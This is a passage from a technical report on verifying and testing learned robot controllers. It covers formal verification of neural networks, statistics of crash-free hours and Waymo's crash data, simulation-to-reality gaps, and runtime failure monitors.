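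*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes an intermediate method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For values from −0.1 to 0.3, the upper line is 0.75 × (value + 0.1). Substituting this line for the second ReLU gives y ≥ 0.25 × x1 − 1.75 × x2 + 0.375, so y is never below −0.05.

| Method | Range of y | Proves y ≥ 0? |
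|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.2 to 0.5 | no |
| Straight lines | −0.05 to 0.4 | no |
| Splitting on the sign | 0 to 0.4 | yes |

The exact method needed only two cases because the value inside the first ReLU is always positive. Each additional ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 32 of them can produce 4.3 billion. Verifiers reduce this number by computing quick bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are inconclusive. Still, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known method is fast on all of them.

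A verifier that never splits is faster but often returns "unknown" instead of establishing whether the network is safe. Its bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals in place of some tighter bounds, the results shifted by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

### Checking 780 navigation policies

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a verifier to choose among policies with similar success rates. Their robot, a small wheeled Turtlebot 3, had no map. Each policy received distances from seven lidar beams, 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It then chose to move forward, turn left or turn right. The networks had only 32 ReLUs each. The team trained policies with three reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept 780 that had reached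 the target in at least 96% of training attempts.

They checked six properties. Three require the policy not to drive the robot forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right and another direction is free. The other three rule out turning on the spot forever, whether always left, always right or alternating between the two.

A full circle takes 12 decisions, and the sensor readings at each step have to be consistent with the earlier ones. The researchers made this consistency easy to express by having the robot turn 30 degrees at a time, which is also the angle between its sensor beams. After each turn, six of the seven readings shift by one beam, and only one is new.

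The verifier found that 752 of the 780 policies could drive into an obstacle at the next step, and that 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two policies that satisfied all six were trained with the PPO algorithm, although most PPO policies failed too.

| Training algorithm | Policies that could collide | Policies that could alternate left and right forever |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 |
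| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 |

To choose between the two remaining policies, the researchers measured "bravery", which depends on how close an obstacle can be before the policy refuses to move forward. One policy needed twice as much free space as the other. The braver policy is preferable because it can take shorter routes and reach targets near obstacles.

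A violation shows that a dangerous combination of readings exists, but not how often the robot will encounter it. Since all 780 policies did well in training, many of these combinations were probably rare there. Still, the researchers reproduced examples of the violations on the physical robot. They also tried a faster search that follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs, but it found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found.

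Passing all six checks doesn't prove that the robot will never hit anything. At a range of 1 m, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart, so a table leg could stand between them. The checks also take much longer when they cover many decisions. Checking a single decision usually took seconds, while checking 12 decisions took hours, and almost a tenth of all checks reached the 12-hour limit. Engineers have to repeat the checks after retraining, because some policies lost a property they had satisfied. This happened 21 times with DDQN but only once with PPO.

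Later work on navigation has added sensor errors. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on every action a policy could choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then measure the share of situations in which all of these actions stay within safety margins. Their policy did best, with 99.1% of situations verified and collisions in 1.7% of runs. A policy trained without a safety constraint had the second-highest verified share, 98.4%, but collided in 15% of runs, while another policy with only 97.4% verified collided in 4%. A higher verified share therefore does not always mean a safer robot, perhaps because the measure weights all sampled situations equally and covers only one action at a time.

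### Results of the 2026 verification competition

In a yearly competition, verifiers attempt the same problems on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property for 1,982 of them and found a counterexample for the other 1,182. The program combines straight-line bounds with splitting and uses a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

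The 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle most networks in robots. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about as many as the navigation policy Idealworks tested, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few signs undecided. Two of the image classifiers are vision transformers, which process images in small squares as vision-language-action models do. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their problems let each pixel change by only 1/255 of the brightness range.

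Outside the competition, the largest examples are similar in size. *Veriphi* (2026) reports verifying 4 of 10 sampled problems for an aircraft-logistics model with 106 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends its method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

For a mobile robot, the size of the change that a proof covers matters as much as the size of the network. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The cart's camera moves 15 cm between frames at top speed, 15,000 times as far.

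Training a network to tolerate larger changes tends to reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks with the same design, trained on small photographs. The one trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the result robust for 66%. For the network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

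Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Some disagreements arise because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. The organisers' long-term goal is for every verifier to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proving the closed loop safe over time

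Most of these proofs concern a single decision, but a robot's movement changes its next sensor reading, which affects its next decision. To prove that the robot stays safe over time, engineers have to analyse the network, the robot and its surroundings together as a closed loop.

One method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible positions and calculates every command the network could give there and every position the robot could reach next. It repeats this for as many steps as required and checks whether any of the positions would involve a collision. Its weakness is that errors accumulate from one step to the next.

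Suppose the cart is between 3.0 and 3.2 m from a pallet. Once a second, its network subtracts 1 m from the distance and sets the speed in m/s to half the result, which gives 1.0 to 1.1 m/s. One second later the cart is 2.0 to 2.1 m away. The range narrows because the cart drives faster when it starts farther back. Interval arithmetic does not track this connection, so it combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, and the longest with the lowest, which gives 1.9 to 2.2 m. After another second the true range is 5 cm wide and the calculated one is 45 cm wide. After seven seconds the calculated range includes a collision, although the real cart never gets closer than 1 m. Tighter bounds slow this growth but take longer to compute.

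Engineers can avoid following every step if they find a set of safe states that the robot never leaves. In the example, the set contains all distances d of at least 1 m. The distance after one step is

d − 0.5 × (d − 1) = 0.5 × d + 0.5

which is at least 1 whenever d is at least 1. A single calculation therefore covers any number of steps. With a real network there is no such simple formula for the speed, so a verifier has to check the condition over the entire set. The competition includes problems of this kind, but they have only two to six state variables and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters. The Turtlebot policies already had nine inputs.

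ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, shows why the closed loop matters. Researchers commonly test verifiers on its neural networks, usually checking one decision at a time. In a 2022 paper cited by *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks of an early prototype together with the motion of the aircraft and found the system unsafe.

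### Images that no formula describes

A verifier can't prove that the cart's detector finds every person, because nobody can specify which images contain one. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could extract pedestrians' positions from an image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), defining a person by their legs, arms, torso and head only replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four others.

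Engineers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one labelled image stays the same if every pixel changes slightly. Such a proof for a photograph of the kneeling worker covers near-identical copies of it, but not the same worker seen from half a metre to the left.

Researchers have proposed several ways around this. CAMUS would include the simulator that generates the images in the proof, because the simulator's settings specify where each pedestrian is. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a second network to generate images from a few numbers describing the scene. In a similar problem from the competition, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance and another estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for a small range of distances and surroundings. A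 proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce, so it would miss the cart's weakness if the generator never produced kneeling workers.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network to define things such as a stop sign. For example, an engineer could prove that a driving network slows the car whenever the second network reports a stop sign. This shows that the two networks agree, but both may miss the same sign. The paper recommends training them on different data to avoid shared errors. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) also uses a learned description of the inputs, and analyses only the last layers of a camera-based driving network developed by Audi. Analysing only these layers makes the proof smaller, but the proof depends on the learned description,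 which may be wrong.

### Assumptions about the world

Even a proof that uses distances instead of images depends on a model of the robot and its surroundings. The calculation for the cart assumed a stationary pallet and a speed that changes instantly. If a person walked towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, a step that began 1 m away would end in a collision. A proof also depends on how quickly the cart can brake. On a wet floor where it could brake at only 0.5 m/s², the cart would need 2.7 m to stop from top speed instead of 1.6 m, and a proof based on the dry-floor distance would no longer apply.

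The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* warns that such assumptions are difficult to specify and verify. One response is to update them during operation. Farrell and colleagues report that the developers of the pipe-following underwater vehicle recalculate, while it is under way, the positions it could reach, to allow for uncertainty about its environment. The analysis then reflects current conditions, provided the vehicle estimates them correctly.

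### Verifying a small module under a large model

General-purpose models are much larger than the networks verifiers can handle, and their possible inputs are harder to enumerate. A vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ instructions that are ten items long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof is feasible only if the set of instructions has a structure the verifier can use, as it would if the cart accepted only orders of the form "take crate A to place B".

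Engineers can instead verify a small supervisor, as they did with the nuclear inspection robot's stop program. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) applies this approach to a farm robot, checking a formal model of its safety controller against requirements from a hazard analysis.

A supervisor can also be learned. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide the policy into two networks. A large network converts the images and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small one, with two layers of 32 units, combines this list with lidar distances or the robot's position to choose the action. They verify only the small network and require each safety property to hold for every possible list, so the proof doesn't depend on whether the large network interprets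 the scene correctly.

The verifier could certify only part of the small network's input range. Outside that part, a safety layer called a shield replaces unsafe actions.

| Test | Certified share of inputs | Success without and with shield | Safety violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Simulated indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
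| Simulated four-legged robot outdoors | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |
| Real indoor robot, 18 runs | 77.1% | 61.1%, 61.1% | 27.8%, 0% |

On the real robot, the shield prevented collisions without reducing the success rate. With the vision-language-action model, it lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, even though the certified share was larger than in the other navigation tests. The size of the reduction depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part and proposes an unsafe action there.

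The certificate is also weaker than an ordinary proof, because the verifier relies on sampling. In the simulated tests, the target was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. If the cart made ten decisions a second and its readings were spread evenly over the certified inputs, this would still allow up to 180 unsafe decisions an hour. The number could be higher if the cart spent most of its time in an aisle where the unsafe inputs were concentrated. Few of these decisions might lead to a collision, but performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

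Like the cart's scanner, the small network can't sense hazards that depend on what an object is. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. The small network would have to rely on the large model to recognise the glass, but the proof is designed to make no assumptions about the large model's output.

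## Testing in simulation and in the field

Proofs work for small networks in surroundings that engineers can describe. For a person detector, or for the whole cart on a busy shift, most of the evidence comes from running the robot and counting what goes wrong. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the number of trials and on whether they still resemble the robot's work.

### What a clean record shows

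Suppose a robot causes dangerous events at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without one is

P(no event) = e^(−r × n)

If r equals 3/n, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is even lower for a robot with a higher rate. After n clean hours, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

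The cart's target, borrowed from performance level d, is fewer than one dangerous event per million hours. Showing this by testing alone takes 3 million hours without a dangerous event, or six years for 100 carts that each run 5,000 hours a year. If one dangerous event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even a cart with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an event.

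Real fleets of new robots are far from such totals. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no dangerous event had occurred in those hours, they would show only that the rate is below 4.6 per 100,000 hours, a limit 46 times the cart's target. Earlier Digits also had to work behind barriers, so their hours are little evidence of how safely the new Digit 5 will work beside people.

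If trials are independent, a robot that succeeds in 94.2% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Fifty successes in 50 trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 94%, and the robot might still fail about once in every 17 attempts.

Both calculations assume that events are independent and that the software and conditions stay the same. Ten thousand clean passes by the same three workers on the same shift are not independent. Adding carts doesn't solve this, because they all run the same network. If a supplier switches to a plastic wrap that interferes with detection, a hundred carts may start missing people in the same week, and years of clean hours with the old wrap would not have revealed the problem.

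A safety layer can make the test much shorter. The cart's limit was 5 missed encounters in 100 million. If the scanner fails to stop the cart in only one in 10,000 of the encounters that the detector misses, the detector can miss up to 5 in 10,000 and the cart still meets its limit. Showing that the detector is this reliable takes 6,000 encounters without a miss, or 300 hours at 20 encounters an hour. The engineer then needs separate evidence for the scanner's failure rate and for the assumption that the scanner and the detector don't tend to fail together.

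### The miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
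|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

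The last row is so demanding because it compares two similar rates. The formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human rate per mile and λ the car's. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. As λ approaches H, the required distance grows without limit. For a car that is only 5% safer than human drivers, it is 215 billion miles.

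Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. They recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies, and writing regulations that authorities revise as evidence arrives.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven farther than a fleet of 100 test cars could. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

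| Outcome of crash | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human baseline per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The difference is too large to be due to chance, despite the small number of crashes. With 95% confidence, the true average is below 9 crashes, and even 9 would be about 85% fewer than for human drivers.

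Evidence from single cities is weaker. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which appears in its data as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo from them. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman criticised the company for suggesting that it was already saving lives. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average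 driver. The fleet now drives millions of miles a week, so it would need less time. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof across many environments will require billions of miles in a wider range of conditions. That is reasonable for deaths and for new places, but the reduction in injury crashes on the streets Waymo already uses is large enough to demonstrate with fewer miles.

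### Choosing the human baseline

The size of the reduction depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the analysis that covers 56.7 million miles.

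Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the crash rate instead would make any driverless fleet look almost twice as bad compared with human drivers.

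The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

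The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where the human baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.27 in the IIHS figures. Unreported crashes explain part of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its baseline towards busy streets, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The weighting makes sense if Waymo's cars mostly drive on those streets, but it has a large effect on the result. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's analysis and 76% fewer by the IIHS figures.

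Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than people have doesn't make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by a similar amount. Neither analysis covers freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow, so the results don't extend to driving on freeways or in snow.

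Waymo's crash results don't extend to other companies. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), nobody can tell how often other companies' vehicles crash per mile. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes this as the lack of a common yardstick for safety claims.

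All this evidence also came after the cars had begun carrying passengers. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and crash statistics to check those decisions later. A warehouse operator with 100 carts also has to decide before deployment, but with far fewer hours of operation as evidence.

### Stretching the evidence with simulation

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test on the road. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

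A more systematic approach starts with a catalogue of scenarios that together make up the operating domain, as the National Academies recommend. Engineers measure the miss rate in each scenario, weight it by how often the scenario occurs, and add up the results, as Pai does for single inputs.

Suppose again that one encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling worker, and that the engineer allots half of the permitted 5 misses per 100 million encounters to these cases. The detector may then miss 2.5 in 10,000 kneeling workers. Showing that it meets this limit takes 12,000 encounters with kneeling workers without a miss. The warehouse would need 6 million working hours to produce that many, while a simulator that runs one every ten seconds needs about 33 hours. However, the engineer still has to observe real workers to learn how often they kneel, and the result holds only if the detector responds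 to simulated workers much as it does to real ones.

Testers can also have a program search for failures. For the cart, the program might render a worker beside a pallet, read the detector's score, and then keep changing the posture, clothing and lighting to lower the score until the detector misses the worker. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoids at Figure AI, recommends deliberately generating difficult environments to test robots trained by trial and error, because testers can't list everything such a robot might do. Engineers have to leave failures found this way out of any calculation of the failure rate, as they do with a verifier's counterexamples.

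A simulator can be a trained network. It predicts the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action, instead of calculating forces and light from equations. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested one by running robot-arm policies from 20 starting positions per task, both in the learned simulator and in reality. On all four tasks, policies that scored higher in the simulator tended to score higher on the real robot. The starting positions came from the same range as the simulator's training data, so the test doesn't show how accurate the predictions are in unusual situations, which matter most for safety.

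### How well simulated results predict real ones

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared how robot arms perform in simulation and in reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired each simulated attempt with a real one. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The paired attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, and in 57 of the 67 disagreements the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in three of nine real ones. The researchers attribute the poor real results on bin tasks largely to the real bin being much lighter than the simulated one, and so easier to push away.

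*SO-101 Bench* advises treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success. This limit doesn't always hold, because *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) report simulators that underestimated real success.

| Study | Simulated success compared with real success | Do comparisons between policies carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| *SO-101 Bench* | 9 to 31 points higher | yes |
| *DREAM* | 7 to 14 points lower, with one exception | yes |
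| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishes | 36 to 66 points lower | yes |

In the dish-stacking task, for example, one policy succeeded in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones. An engineer who doesn't know whether the simulator is too easy or too hard can't correct its results.

Simulation seems better at ranking policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and the results of 752 real attempts at picking up objects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some of the other evidence is weaker because it comes from few policies or few trials. The dish-stacking correlation of 0.88 is based on only three policies, and three pairs of unrelated random numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 16% of the time. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025),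 each version of a policy had only 16 to 27 trials. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%.

Ranking policies in simulation can also fail. The two Idealworks policies scored almost the same in simulation but very differently on the real obstacle course. The better one had been trained on photorealistic images, which probably helped it little in the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also checks whether policies fail under the same changes in simulation and reality, such as a new layout or a reworded instruction. For safety, this is more useful than checking whether average scores match, because engineers need to know which conditions cause failures.

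These studies all measure task success, where failures are common. None measures how well a simulator predicts rare dangerous events. A simulator whose success rates are off by ten percentage points can't establish a rate of 5 in 100 million without other evidence.

### Narrowing the gap

Simulation differs from reality in how things look and how they move. Suppose the cart's simulator assumes braking at 1 m/s², but the loaded cart brakes at only 0.8 m/s² on a dusty floor. With 1.7 m of free floor before an obstacle, the simulated cart stops from top speed in time, but the real one needs about 1.9 m and hits the obstacle.

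The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot, here by timing a few dozen stops with different loads, and correct the simulator. Engineers can also rebuild the real scene from photographs. The 2025 study used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can display from any viewpoint. The researchers also matched the colours of the simulated images to those of the real camera. They attribute the remaining differences to appearance, motion and the small number of trials.

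Where measurement is impractical, engineers can use domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, lighting and camera position from one simulated run to the next. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work with the real values, provided they fall inside it. If the cart's simulated braking varied between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s², its braking on the dusty floor would still fall outside the range.

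Engineers then have to check the simulator against reality. For the cart, they could stage a few hundred encounters with a dummy worker, repeat each one in simulation and compare the results case by case. They should record how each failure happened as well as count the failures, because a cart that sometimes stops too early and one that sometimes stops too late could both succeed in 90% of encounters. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical.

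### What spoils a test

A test overstates performance when its cases resemble the training cases too closely. The cart's camera takes ten images a second, so consecutive images are almost identical. If developers assign images at random to training and testing, most test images will have a near-copy in the training data, and the detector can score well by recognising particular workers and shelves. To avoid this, the developers can reserve whole shifts or buildings for testing. Even then, both sets may contain the same accidental clue, such as orange vests on every worker. The National Academies recommend altering backgrounds and other irrelevant details to see whether the system's output changes.

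Repeating a test until something passes has a similar effect. A policy with a true success rate of 90% has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. But if developers test 20 versions with this success rate, there is a 10% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. The chosen version then needs a new test that wasn't used to choose it.

An overall miss rate can hide poor performance on one group of people. Ten thousand encounters without a miss show an overall miss rate below 3 in 10,000, but they show almost nothing about kneeling workers if only one encounter involved a kneeling worker. Engineers can avoid this by applying the rule of three to each group separately. For example, no misses in 300 encounters with kneeling workers would show a miss rate below 1% for that posture.

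### When an update makes old hours less relevant

The rule of three applies only if the software stays the same, but developers keep changing it. If 100 carts receive a new version every month, they run each version for about 42,000 hours in total. Even a month without a dangerous event would show only that the rate is below 72 such events per million hours.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions. Since the fleet is growing, recent miles make up a larger share of the total. Combining the miles is a sensible way to estimate the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release. A release that covered 5 million miles would have about 3 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and 19 at the human rate. Waymo could detect a release that was as dangerous as human drivers, but probably not one that had about 5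 crashes and was 50% worse than the previous release.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed. If the developers retrain the cart's person detector, earlier hours still count as evidence for the brakes and scanner. If they change only the route planner, most of the evidence for the detector remains valid, although the cart may now encounter people in different aisles and lighting.

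Recorded data can recover some of what an update loses. Engineers can run the old and new detectors on stored camera images and examine every case where the two disagree, starting with people only the old detector found. This doesn't work as well for a driving policy, because once the new policy steers differently, the recording no longer shows what the cart's camera would have seen. Engineers then need a simulator to generate those images.

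A robot that keeps learning while it works keeps changing, so testers cannot accumulate test hours on one fixed version. Kolhar argues that they therefore have to examine how the robot learns as well as how it currently behaves. For a robot that asks people for corrections, he would separately test whether it recognises when it is uncertain and whether each correction changes its behaviour safely and accurately.

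## Detecting situations the robot was not trained for

Even a long test covers only the situations that occurred during it. If the warehouse later changes its lighting or its plastic wrap, the cart's person detector will still produce a result for every image, but some results may be wrong. A runtime monitor is software that checks a learned component during operation and signals when its output has become unreliable. The cart can then slow down before a wrong result causes harm, provided the signal comes early enough and false alarms are rare enough that people still respond to alarms.

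### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A classifier usually has no label for "unfamiliar". It computes a score for each label it has and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the only labels are "pallet" and "person", with scores a and b, the conversion is

P(pallet) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

When the network's score for "pallet" exceeds its score for the other class by 2, the probability of "pallet" is 88%. When the difference is 6, the probability is 99.8%. Suppose the network relies on shininess because most pallets in its training images had plastic wrap. A worker in a reflective rain cape may be far shinier than those pallets. If this raises the difference from 2 to 6, the network will be more confident that the worker is a pallet than it is about a typical pallet.

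Classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, according to *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). An input may be unfamiliar because the surroundings have changed, as when a company trains a drone's vision on daytime images and then flies it at night. Even in unchanged surroundings, an input can be so rare that the training data barely covered it, as with the kneeling worker.

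### Unusual images and endangered tasks

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should ask whether an error would endanger the robot's task, not just whether an input is unfamiliar. In their example, a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away will probably be fine, but one that misses a nearby tree may crash. Similarly, if the cart's monitor measured only unfamiliarity, it could raise an alarm over harmless festive decorations on the shelves. It could also miss the danger to a worker in a grey jacket beside grey plastic wrap, because the image may be fairly ordinary.

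The monitor also has to distinguish occasional errors from lasting ones. Developers train a network on shuffled images from many days, but a vehicle usually encounters only one kind of weather on a trip, so weather can cause lasting errors.

### What the monitors measure

One kind of monitor compares the outputs of several networks trained separately for the same task. If three detectors give a 90%, 85% and 20% probability that an image contains a person, their disagreement is a sign that the robot may not have been trained for the situation. The method requires extra computation, and it fails when all the networks have the same weakness. For example, three detectors trained on the same images may all label a kneeling worker as a pallet.

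Another kind measures how far an input is from the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, so engineers usually compare the numbers that the network computes just before its output. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of numbers for the current input, μ is the average of each number over the training data, and Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If the list has only one number, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives D² = ((16 − 10) / 2)² = 9.

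A monitor can also check one sensor against another. If the cart's laser scanner detects an object two metres ahead and the camera network detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs no training data, but it can't detect an error that both sensors make, or a wrong label on an object that both detect.

Some monitors for policies check whether the robot's successive plans agree. A vision-language-action model often replans before it has finished carrying out the previous plan, so the two plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the overlapping parts differ and divides the result by the amount of movement, because a mismatch matters more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. If the old plan put a gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm, a new plan of 31, 33 and 35 cm differs by 1 cm on average over 4 cm of movement, which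 gives a score of 0.25. A new plan of 40, 38 and 36 cm differs by 6 cm on average, which gives 1.5. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either this score or the distance from the training data is too high. The score tends to catch jerky movements, and the distance tends to catch a robot that keeps repeating a failed action.

### A failure detector that reads the policy's internal numbers

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the numbers in a vision-language-action model's last layer. Each training run is labeled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when it went wrong. In one version, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the monitor adds these up. Training raises the total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

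The researchers compared SAFE with other monitors on tasks that were not in the monitors' training data. The percentages below give the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the monitor uses | Average score on new tasks in simulation |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own output | 61.6 |
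| Disagreement between ten actions sampled from the model | 70.8 |
| Consistency of successive plans | 73.7 |
| Distance from recorded successes and failures | 73.9 |
| SAFE | 78.0 |

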